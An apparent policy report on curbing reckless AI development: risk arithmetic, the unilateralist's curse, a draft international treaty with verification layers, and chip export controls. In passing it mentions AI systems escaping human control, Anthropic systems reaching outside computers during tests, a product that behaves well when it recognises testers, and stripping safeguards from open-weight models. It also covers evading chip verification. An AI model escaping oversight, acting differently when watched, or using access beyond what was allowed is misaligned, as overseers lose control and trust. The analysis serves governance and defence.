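# Stopping reckless AI development with and without global coordination

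## The problem of the least careful developer

Reckless AI development is building or releasing artificial intelligence without safeguards proportionate to the harm it could do. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) includes a statement in which researchers from China, the United States, Britain and elsewhere warned that AI systems might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction, and that later systems might escape human control.

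Developers differ in how seriously they take such warnings, and one developer's caution does not protect against another's carelessness. A company that spends six months testing a model lowers the risk from that model, but not from one that a competitor releases untested the same week. Governments could address this by setting common limits, but they have not agreed on any. If they never do, it is an open question what could stop reckless development over the next ten years, and how much developers' own awareness of the danger would help.

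### Models, compute and open weights

The AI models discussed here are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer or a piece of software. During training, computers adjust these numbers little by little while processing huge quantities of data. A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time.

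Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It is only a rough guide to what the model can do, but governments like to use it because large amounts require specialised chips, electricity and buildings, which outsiders can count. That advantage may fade. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect better algorithms to eventually make even superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) possible on widely accessible hardware.

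Safeguards keep a model from being misused or from acting outside its orders. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor what customers do with it and limit who gets access. Monitoring, access limits and the simplest safeguard, an off switch, work only while the model is on machines that the developer controls. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic, a leading American developer, to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, the company could not tell which users were foreign, and it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days.

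The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Nobody can recall all the copies, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the developer cannot make users install a fix. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes how users can bypass the built-in safeguards, or change the model's behaviour at minimal cost by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on their own data). Official bodies in Britain and the United States have acknowledged that withholding the weights is among the strongest safeguards available, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) finds no clear procedure for deciding when to do so.

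Open release is not reckless in itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that closed weights can hinder open science and concentrate power. It also says that open models are only several months behind the best closed ones. This capability lag is the time between when a restricted model reaches a capability and when an unrestricted or open-weight model matches it.

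### Three kinds of unrestricted actor

An unrestricted actor is a person, group, company or state that builds or runs AI without effective limits on harmful use. The limits may be missing by choice, through carelessness, or because no rule applies. In their 2023 statement, the scientists asked governments to guard against "malicious or careless actors" and to "rein in reckless competition". Measures that work on malicious actors may not work on careless ones or on reckless competitors.

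Malicious users rarely need to build a model, because they can run an open-weight one with its safeguards removed, where no company can see what they do. Because they want to cause harm, warning them that a model is dangerous will not deter them and may attract them.

A careless developer causes harm unintentionally, through a mistake or misjudgement. It need not be a fringe company. Biometric Update reports that Anthropic's systems reached other organisations' computers during tests, after a configuration error gave them access to the internet. Information does help in this case, because a developer that learns of a flaw has good reason to fix it.

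Other developers understand the danger and accept it in order to win. Rendall and colleagues argue that building advanced AI is faster and easier without regard for safety, so those who skip the safety work may finish first, and fear of losing to them can drive otherwise responsible actors to cut corners. They quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and think that officials in an AI race might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind a rival.

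The term "reckless developer" covers both careless companies and those that knowingly gamble. They differ in safety awareness, which combines a developer's understanding that its own system could cause severe harm with its willingness to act on that understanding, even when that means giving something up. A careless developer doesn't understand the danger well enough, while a gambling developer understands it but isn't willing to make the sacrifice, so more evidence of danger may not change what it does.

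### Ten developers and one exception

A hypothetical example shows why it is not enough for most developers to be careful. Suppose that ten developers each have a 1% chance every year of a release that ends in disaster, and that each chance is independent of the others. The chance that all ten avoid disaster for ten years is 0.99 to the power of 100 (ten developers times ten years), or about 37%. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore about 63%.

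If nine of the ten developers cut their yearly chance to 0.1% and the tenth changes nothing, the total drops to about 17%. If the tenth is much worse than the others ever were, at 5% a year, the total is about 45%.

| Nine developers, yearly chance each | Tenth developer, yearly chance | At least one disaster in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 17% |
| 1% | 5% | 76% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 45% |
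| 0 (all nine shut down) | 5% | 40% |

Caution among the nine lowers the total chance of disaster from 63% to 17% when the tenth developer is ordinary, and from 76% to 45% when the tenth is reckless. Most of that 45% comes from the reckless developer, which would leave a 40% chance of disaster even if the other nine shut down permanently. Small independent risks nearly sum, so one developer at 5% a year adds about as much risk as fifty at 0.1%. The typical company's risk of 0.1% a year is therefore a poor guide to the total danger.

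Treating the risks as independent is a simplification. Real developers copy one another's methods and hire one another's staff, so the same hidden flaw may sit in several models at once. Disasters then tend to cluster, which makes the chance of at least one somewhat lower than the multiplication gives. Rivalry raises that chance, because a reckless competitor can push the nine careful developers back towards a 1% risk. The number ten is also arbitrary. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns, although it is unclear how many could have built anything dangerous.

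### The unilateralist's curse

The example assumed a reckless tenth developer. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why someone is likely to go ahead when the others hold back, even in a group where everybody means well. One of its cases is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century many people could have brought them to the country, and almost none did. In 1859 a landowner, Thomas Austin, thought that a few could do little harm, and his decision was enough to introduce them.

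In their model, *N* agents each consider an initiative whose true value to everyone is *V*\*. Each agent estimates *V*\* with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the initiative is harmful, a single agent wrongly goes ahead with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*), where *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, and the probability that at least one agent does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, one agent acting alone goes ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead is about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten.

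Nobody in the model is selfish or biased, but whoever most underestimates the harm is the one who acts. The outcome therefore depends on the most optimistic estimate in the group, which gets further from the truth as the group grows, even as the average estimate gets closer to it.

An agent who knows this should act only if its estimate is some way above zero. In a version of the model where good and bad initiatives are equally likely, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that two agents should each hold back until their estimate passes 0.54, and four agents until it passes 1. Groups can also pool their evidence or defer to a common decision, as American microbiologists did in 1974, when they stopped work on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar had agreed on guidelines. Deferring to the law of one's own country helps less, because the curse then recurs among countries, and the one that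 thinks best of the initiative is the most likely to permit it.

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments, including scenario studies with elected policymakers, doctors and AI researchers, in which people usually acted alone too readily. The exception was when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high. They then held back because they wanted to avoid sole blame for a bad outcome. This is mildly encouraging for frontier AI, which only a handful of companies are developing, but much less so for an open-weight model that thousands of people can use. The participants also shared a goal, which rival companies do not.

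A serious objection is that a good deal of past progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have worked well in the past. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, builds its case on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that the successes may simply be easier to remember, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, which the curse happened to offset. The objection seems strong for leaked documents and unpopular science, where a mistake does limited damage, but it is weaker for the release of a dangerous model, which nobody can undo.

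Rendall and colleagues apply the curse directly to AI, with "the least cautious actor determining the outcome". The curse explains careless developers better than it explains malicious users and gamblers, who are not making an honest mistake about the common good. Those two groups are an additional problem, which pooling evidence will not solve.

### What the absence of global coordination looks like

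Global coordination would mean limits on AI development that every state able to build dangerous systems accepts and can verify. No such limits exist, but some governments have their own rules. Biometric Update contrasts binding laws in California and the European Union with a voluntary federal process in the United States. No US federal law requires developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, according to the Slovenian newspaper Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, while China has extensive rules and divides oversight among several agencies. A company that builds a system in one country, hosts it in another and sells it worldwide faces different rules in each.

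Six American companies pledged internal controls and outside audits in a White House accord signed in September 2026, but IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* notes that the accord creates no enforceable federal requirements. Associated Press' *King Charles III and Tech Leaders Unveil Principles* (2026) reports that the British king and the major AI companies presented principles for "responsible development" in December. The United Nations is due to hold a global dialogue on AI governance in May 2027. The United States and China have also agreed to a dialogue, but War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* observes that it includes no enforcement or verification.

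Moving from talks to limits is hard partly because a single party can block an agreement that needs everyone's consent, a mirror image of the unilateralist's curse. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, nearly 100 countries pressed for the quick adoption of binding rules on autonomous weapons. The United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed, and the forum's rules required unanimity. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), the result was two more years of proposals for rules that may turn out to be optional.

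Five answers to the problem compete, and each works on a different part of the ten-developer sum.

- A binding agreement would put the same ceiling on all ten developers, with verification, meaning some way for each party to check that the others are keeping to it.
- Chip controls and threats would keep the number of dangerous developers small, by denying rivals the hardware for frontier training and, in the harsher version, by threatening to sabotage projects that get too far.
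- National laws would lower the risk from every developer within a government's reach, without waiting for other governments to act.
- Self-restraint relies on the safety awareness of developers, many of which publish safety frameworks stating which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do on finding them.
- Defence and adaptation assumes that some developer will fail regardless, and uses the adaptation window, the period before unrestricted actors have a capability, to make that failure less destructive.

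## The case for a binding international agreement

In the ten-developer example, even if nine developers shut down permanently, the tenth would still leave a 40% chance of disaster. Supporters of a binding agreement conclude that a limit has to cover every developer, and that rivals will accept one only if they can check on each other. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted fifteen articles for such a treaty, with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

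Supporters of a binding international agreement want to stop anyone from building superintelligence until there is good evidence that people can control it, which may take decades. They note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from advanced AI at around 10%, and that no government accepts odds like that from nuclear power. They think a narrower halt would only buy time. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

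In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that governments would have reason to sign such a treaty and keep to it. They believe that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, including its builders, so a government that understood this would gain nothing by cheating. They point out that North Korea broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has not used them. They think people who expect cheating are picturing a leader who sees a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, and they concede that some state might take that bet.

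The argument therefore depends on how large leaders believe the risk is. A 5% risk would not deter the officials Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worried about, who would rather gamble than fall behind a rival. To restrain such leaders, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on outside pressure from a coalition of great powers that treats any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to its own survival.

### Limits on training, chips and research

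Scher and colleagues would ban every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to disclose its code and data beforehand, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Nobody could use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.

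These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the proposed maximum, and 50 to 100 models had already exceeded that maximum by then. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models' capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. They chose a cautious figure because a limit set too high might be impossible to correct later.

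Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre AI chips or their equivalent (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to house them in a declared and monitored data centre. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. The number 16 follows from the training limits. At optimistic but realistic speeds, a group with 16 unmonitored H100s would need 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, where supervision begins, and two years to perform 10²⁴, where the ban begins.

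Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Few companies could evade them, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them. China's own chip industry is a growing exception, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Members could trade tracked chips fairly freely. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a state might otherwise join the agreement, build up a chip industry and then leave.

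The limits on research are the most contentious part. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, so a cap on computation alone would gradually stop working. They would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, research on spreading a training run across many unmonitored sites, and the design of more efficient AI chips. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but think this one is unavoidable.

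Enforcement would rely on monitoring the small number of people with the necessary skills. The draft's commentary puts the research staff of the top AI companies at roughly 5,000 and attendance at the main conferences at about 70,000. Governments would interview researchers, keep track of who employs them and place auditors in high-risk organisations. A few people developing a new approach on ordinary computers could still escape notice.

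People could keep using the AI models they already have, and developers could keep building specialised systems for medicine, science or self-driving cars, with exemptions for larger training runs that officials judge safe. Scher and colleagues don't try to withdraw existing open-weight models, so a malicious user could keep running whatever was public when the treaty took effect, but the treaty would prevent the release of more dangerous models.

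It also assumes that existing models cannot do much to advance AI research, a judgement Scher and colleagues made in August 2025. If that is no longer true when governments sign, inspectors will also have to police how people use models, which is much harder than policing how they train them.

### Joining, enforcement and states outside

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign all of this soon. Their proposed path begins with declarations by the United States and China, such as a promise not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. Both countries would also start tracking chips. Confidential yearly disclosures about the most consequential systems and advance notice of large training runs would come next. The two governments would then negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them before the full treaty took effect. The halt would last until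 researchers had solved the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.

Once the treaty was in force, officials would start with the biggest clusters. They would place clusters of more than 10,000 H100s under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Bringing the rest under monitoring, down to clusters of 16 H100s, would take two years.

An Executive Council would run the agreement. It would begin with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. A state accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then order an inspection, and the state would have to give inspectors access within 24 hours. If the Council found a violation, it could demand extra monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions.

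At the top of the ladder are "Protective Actions": cyber-sabotage, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. A state taking such action would have to publish its reasons and the conditions on which it would stop. It could not use the action as a pretext for annexation or regime change, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. (Sabotage also has advocates as a standing threat that needs no treaty.)

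States that stay out would face the same measures. Members would not normally sell them AI chips or the machines to make them, and could attack a project aimed at superintelligence wherever it was. A member leaving the agreement would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. In return for joining, states could own and use AI chips under supervision.

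Yudkowsky and Soares are blunter in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they accept military force as a last resort against a state that presses ahead, and even war if that state escalates. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. The strike shows that a great power will use force against a much weaker state, but it is poor evidence of what the United States and China would do to each other.

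### How members would check on one another

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the checking into four claims that a state would have to prove:

- It used its declared chips in the way it reported.
- The models, data and code that it declared follow the rules.
- Its declared data centres did no other large jobs.
- It has no hidden data centres.

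A cheating state needs only one of these checks to fail, and it will choose the weakest. If inspectors would catch a false report 95% of the time but a hidden site only 30% of the time, the state will hide a site and face a 30% chance of being caught.

Their working paper, which had not been formally peer reviewed, draws on 18 expert interviews and describes six layers of verification. Each layer could in principle cover all four claims.

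| Layer | What it can reveal | What can defeat it | Position in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which code and data each chip ran | Hacking, design flaws, a manufacturer that one side distrusts | Limited versions on sale, probably hackable |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Traffic that does not fit the declared job | Tampering with the taps | Devices and analysis methods still in development |
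| Power meters and other sensors, plus reruns of declared work | More computing than the declared jobs explain | Faked results, or jobs small enough to hide in the margin of error | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything an insider knows | A small, loyal team | Usable with little preparation |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts that do not match | People who lie well | Usable with little preparation |
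| National intelligence | Secret sites, purchases and plans | Good concealment, or allies who doubt the evidence | Already in use |

Security features inside the chips would give the clearest view, because the chip would sign a record of its work, but they are hard to trust. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 across its own and AMD's relevant security technologies. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

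Separate devices avoid that problem. Inspectors could rerun random pieces of a declared training job to see whether they get the same result, then compare the data centre's power use with what the declared jobs should need. Unexplained extra power use would suggest secret work. But each side would fear that the other's meters were built for spying or sabotage, so the two would have to agree on simple designs, watch the manufacturing together and take random samples apart.

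*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rated the technological readiness of 35 measures, 15 of them high, 12 medium and 8 low. Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres, espionage and whistleblowing all rated high. Tracking chips remotely or controlling them through built-in hardware rated low, meaning that not even a working prototype existed. A high rating means only that no technical obstacle remains, so a measure can rate high even if no government has the programme running. The raters belong to the MIRI team that wrote the draft treaty, so they are not independent judges of whether it could work.

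They rate data-centre-level monitoring as ready, whereas Baker and colleagues see unsolved problems with it. The most likely explanation is that the two groups have different tasks in mind. Cutting the power or restricting the cables is easy compared with proving that a data centre ran one particular job and no other.

The draft treaty relies at first on the easier task. Inspectors would work inside the data centres, and operators could link their chips with cables too slow for training, which needs far faster connections than running a finished model. If nobody could verify what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch them off. These measures are crude and expensive, but they require no new technology.

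### One hidden cluster

Suppose a member state secretly keeps 1,000 H100s in a disused factory. The table shows how long hidden clusters of different sizes would need for a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP and for a run a hundred times larger, using the draft treaty's assumptions about speed.

| Hidden H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Most useful evidence for foreign inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
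| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Sales records, smuggling investigations, whistleblowers |
| 100 | 117 days | 32 years | The same, plus inspections |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | The same, with some help from satellites |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 117 days | Satellites, electricity data and all of the above |

The factory would break the treaty in 12 days. The resulting model would not be very alarming by itself, since with 2025 methods it would be trained with a third of the computation used for DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can download. To train a much more capable model than these within a few months, the state would need closer to 10,000 chips, or much better algorithms.

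Most of the technical layers would not detect the factory. Taps and meters sit in declared data centres, so they would help only if the state had taken its chips from one of them. Chips that cannot run without a licence would solve the problem, but nobody has made them secure enough. The H100s would draw about 0.7 megawatts before cooling, roughly as much as 1,000 American homes, and Scher and colleagues do not count on electricity data to reveal a site that size.

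That leaves sales records and people. The records miss many chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and the factory would need only 1% of the lower figure. However, its builders, cooling engineers, hardware suppliers and researchers would all know something. Nobody has measured how likely whistleblowing, interviews or foreign intelligence would be to expose the site, but if each had an independent 50% chance within a year, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one succeeded. The real figure is probably lower, because a state that picks loyal staff weakens both whistleblowing and interviews at once.

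A cluster of 10,000 chips is much easier to find because it draws ten times the power, needs its own electrical equipment and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Verification therefore looks fairly strong against a cluster large enough to overtake the best existing models quickly, but weak against one just large enough to break the rules. Baker and colleagues designed their layers for jobs that occupy thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 10²⁵ operations, ten times the draft treaty's limit, so enforcing the treaty would require finer detection than those layers were meant to provide.

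Finding the factory might not be enough, because a surprise inspection needs the unanimous consent of the Executive Council. The United States and China can together order an inspection in a third country, but either can veto one on its own territory. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and the draft treaty would let a state take protective action on credible evidence without a vote. Between its two founders, then, the treaty would mainly supply information, and the harm that each could do to the other, even without a treaty, would deter cheating.

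### Weaker designs

Governments could instead agree on red lines, a short list of abilities that no AI system may have, such as copying itself onto other computers without human help. This would be easier to sign because ordinary development would continue. But red lines lack the safety margin that a limit on training provides, because developers usually learn what a model can do after they have trained it, when the weights already exist and could be stolen. A careless developer might not test for the banned abilities at all.

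An international agency could inspect AI development while letting the most capable models keep improving. The usual template is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities and refers apparent violations to governments, mainly through the United Nations Security Council. An AI agency might require tests for weapons-related abilities before any large-scale release, or license large training runs. This approach works only if inspectors can tell a safe model from a dangerous one, and Scher and colleagues think no regulator knows how to do this for very advanced systems.

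A third design, which needs fewer signatories, is for a group of large economies to adopt common safety standards and shut out companies that fail to meet them. This would put pressure on any developer that wants customers in those countries, whether or not its own government joined. It would have little effect on military projects, models used only inside a company, or open-weight models given away free. Baker and colleagues add that a dishonest developer might recognise the testers and make its product behave well for them. Market penalties could restrain a company that is careless or taking risks for profit, but they would hardly deter a malicious user.

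Some proposed agreements restrict fewer activities rather than set weaker limits. Barnett and colleagues propose a worldwide pause in the production of new AI chips. There are only dozens of advanced chip factories, and rivals could use satellites and electricity data to confirm that production had stopped, without examining any software. The world would lose every benefit that new chips would have brought, and the chips already in use would stay unregulated unless governments added other rules. The pause would also achieve less the later it began, because more chips would already be in use. In mid-2025, Barnett and colleagues cited a forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years.

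### If only the careful join

A treaty that only cautious states join could make matters worse. Baker and colleagues point out that a state that secures its own AI systems while others do not may weaken its industry and still face danger from the others' systems. In the ten-developer example, a complete shutdown by the nine careful developers lowered the total risk only slightly. It would also leave the reckless developer in the lead and free to recruit the staff the others let go.

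Scher and colleagues accept that a halt has to reach every country, and they propose starting with the United States and China. An agreement led by those two would cover most frontier development from the start. The two countries could offer other states security and access to computing, and could deny chips to those that refused. Most governments would probably join on those terms, and the rest would struggle to build a large cluster without foreign hardware.

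This is a good answer for countries that import their chips, but it depends entirely on both founders, the United States and China, taking part. The objection would still apply almost fully to a coalition of the United States and its allies without China. The early stages of the draft treaty carry less risk because declarations, chip tracking and notice of training runs barely slow anyone down, but for the same reason they do little to stop a reckless developer.

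### The power of the enforcing body

A government could use the same enforcement system to control more than AI. Two states would decide who gets inspected and could amend the treaty without the other members' votes. Their officials would interview researchers around the world and track where they work. A government could label a critic's work restricted research, or use an inspection to hold back a commercial rival. Scher and colleagues even raise the possibility of extending the definition of crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence.

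They acknowledge the risk of authoritarian abuse but argue that this risk is greater on the present course. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. Barnett and colleagues add that waiting would make regulation more intrusive, because governments would have to police the use of dangerous models as well as their creation.

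Careful design could reduce the danger. Baker and colleagues would monitor only very large computing projects, so inspectors would have no reason to look at home computers or small firms. Secure hardware could run the inspectors' tests and release only a pass or a fail, which would keep the model secret. If chips had a remote off switch, several parties would have to approve its use. The draft treaty already covers more than Baker and colleagues would, since its threshold of 16 chips would reach many universities and small companies.

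The strength of this defence depends on what one expects from superintelligence. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet make it obey its owners, and if they are right, extinction is a worse prospect than an overbearing inspectorate. If owners can control it, a handful of them might gain enormous power, which Scher and colleagues also consider worse than the treaty. Someone who expects no superintelligence for decades sees mostly the treaty's drawbacks, and would have reason to ask for an expiry date and an independent court. The draft runs indefinitely, and the Executive Council, rather than a court, reviews complaints about the use of force, even when one of the Council's two members used it.

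## The case for denying chips and threatening sabotage

A treaty restrains only the governments that agree to it. Some strategists think a few leading states could hold back the others without their consent, because frontier AI depends on scarce chips and on data centres that are hard to hide or defend. A state that controls the chip supply can refuse to sell to its rivals, while other states can threaten to sabotage their rivals' AI projects.

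### Why chips are a choke point

AI chips depend on a few suppliers with hardly any competitors, such as ASML and TSMC. A less familiar bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Without enough of it, a fast processor sits idle much of the time. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

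In December 2024 the United States tightened its export controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), the change also brought more foreign-made products under American rules. The controls have to cover foreign-made products because most of the key suppliers are Dutch, South Korean or Taiwanese.

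*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips with enriched uranium. Both are physical, hard to produce and closely tied to the power of the final product. Unlike uranium, however, chips become more useful as algorithms improve. The estimate behind the draft treaty is that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. If that continues, a developer will need only one twenty-seventh as much after three years. Denying a rival chips can therefore keep it behind the frontier but cannot hold it below a fixed level of danger for ten years.

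China's own factories also limit how long denial can work. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In December 2025 Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated Huawei's output at about 5% of Nvidia's, measured by total computing power. He expected the share to fall to about 2% by 2027 because Nvidia was growing faster. Both men support the controls, and outsiders have no reliable count of Chinese production, so the true figures could be higher.

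### What a lead would buy

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to use that gap to gain time. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that withholding chips and chipmaking equipment from China for a few years would let democracies build powerful AI more carefully and still stay ahead. American companies would still compete with one another, but their own government could regulate that competition.

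Suppose that American developers are 12 months ahead and that safety work makes them 20% slower than their Chinese rivals. Their lead would shrink by a fifth of a month every month, so it would last five years. A six-month lead would last two and a half years. On these figures, denying chips could keep American developers ahead for a useful part of the next decade, and for longer if the controls also slowed the Chinese developers.

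Amodei's argument assumes that the leader will use the time its lead provides to be cautious. Export licences do not require this, and a company more worried about its American competitors than its Chinese ones might use the whole lead to go faster. The argument therefore depends on national regulation as well as effective chip controls.

### How buyers get round the controls

Under an export licence system, a company that wants to sell a listed chip must first tell the government who will receive it and what it is for. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides whether to grant the licence. The rules still apply to the chip after the first sale, so a Malaysian company may need American permission to resell it.

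Chinese developers have several ways to get computing power or a substitute for it, and each calls for a different restriction.

| Route | Main restriction | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips directly | Licences, with a ban on the most advanced chips | Approved sales of older chips |
| Buying through a foreign subsidiary | Licences for companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operate | Concealed ownership |
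| Smuggling | Inspections, customer checks and prosecutions | False papers and dummy servers |
| Renting chips abroad | Licences above a size threshold | Smaller rentals |
| Making chips in China | Controls on memory and chipmaking equipment | Older equipment and Chinese substitutes |
| Training on an American model's answers | Mostly the developer's own account checks | Fraudulent accounts |

The United States has chosen to partly open the direct route. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced in January that officials would consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, a seller may ship up to half as much of a product to China as it ships for use in the United States. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory, so sales on that scale would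 greatly narrow the gap that Amodei wants to preserve.

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers move. The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached China illegally in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That is 70% of the most Kessler thought Huawei could make in 2025. The MIRI treaty team's estimate of the total also has a very wide range.

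Chip smuggling methods can be simple. News' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026) describes a US indictment alleging that smugglers used hairdryers to move serial-number labels from real servers to dummies, hiding that the real ones had gone to China. An inspector who only counted boxes and read labels could miss the swap. US officials have reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

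### Chips that report where they are

A more systematic answer is to check a chip's location by timing its replies to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, so the round-trip time sets a maximum distance. A reply within 4 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 600 kilometres away. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres from a server in Singapore, would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but cannot speed it up.

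Hendrycks and colleagues expect this method to locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. They think manufacturers could add it to existing chips by updating the firmware, the software closest to the hardware. A chip could also shut down outside its permitted area, or need a new licence periodically to keep running.

Barnett and colleagues were less optimistic in 2025, when they gave remote tracking and built-in controls their lowest readiness rating. Later that year, Nvidia said it had built location software that customers could choose to install. The weak point is the secret key, because a smuggler who extracts it can set up a computer in Singapore to answer on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the checks would be imperfect and present them as a supplement to inspections.

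Three US House committee chairmen want to go further. National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access* reports that in November 2026 they asked Congress to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The act would require location checks on exported chips.

### The rule of November 2026

A location check does not help when a company in Beijing uses a chip that stays in Malaysia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips after the United States restricted sales to China. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could apparently still rent time on them legally. The Tech Portal reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, enough for about 160,000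 H100s at $30,000 each. Megaspeed denies diverting any to China.

On 16 November 2026 the US government announced a rule against smuggling and renting advanced AI chips, which took effect three days later. Sellers now need a licence to ship these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that recipients with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt if the government receives reports on the shipments. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the reports are monthly.

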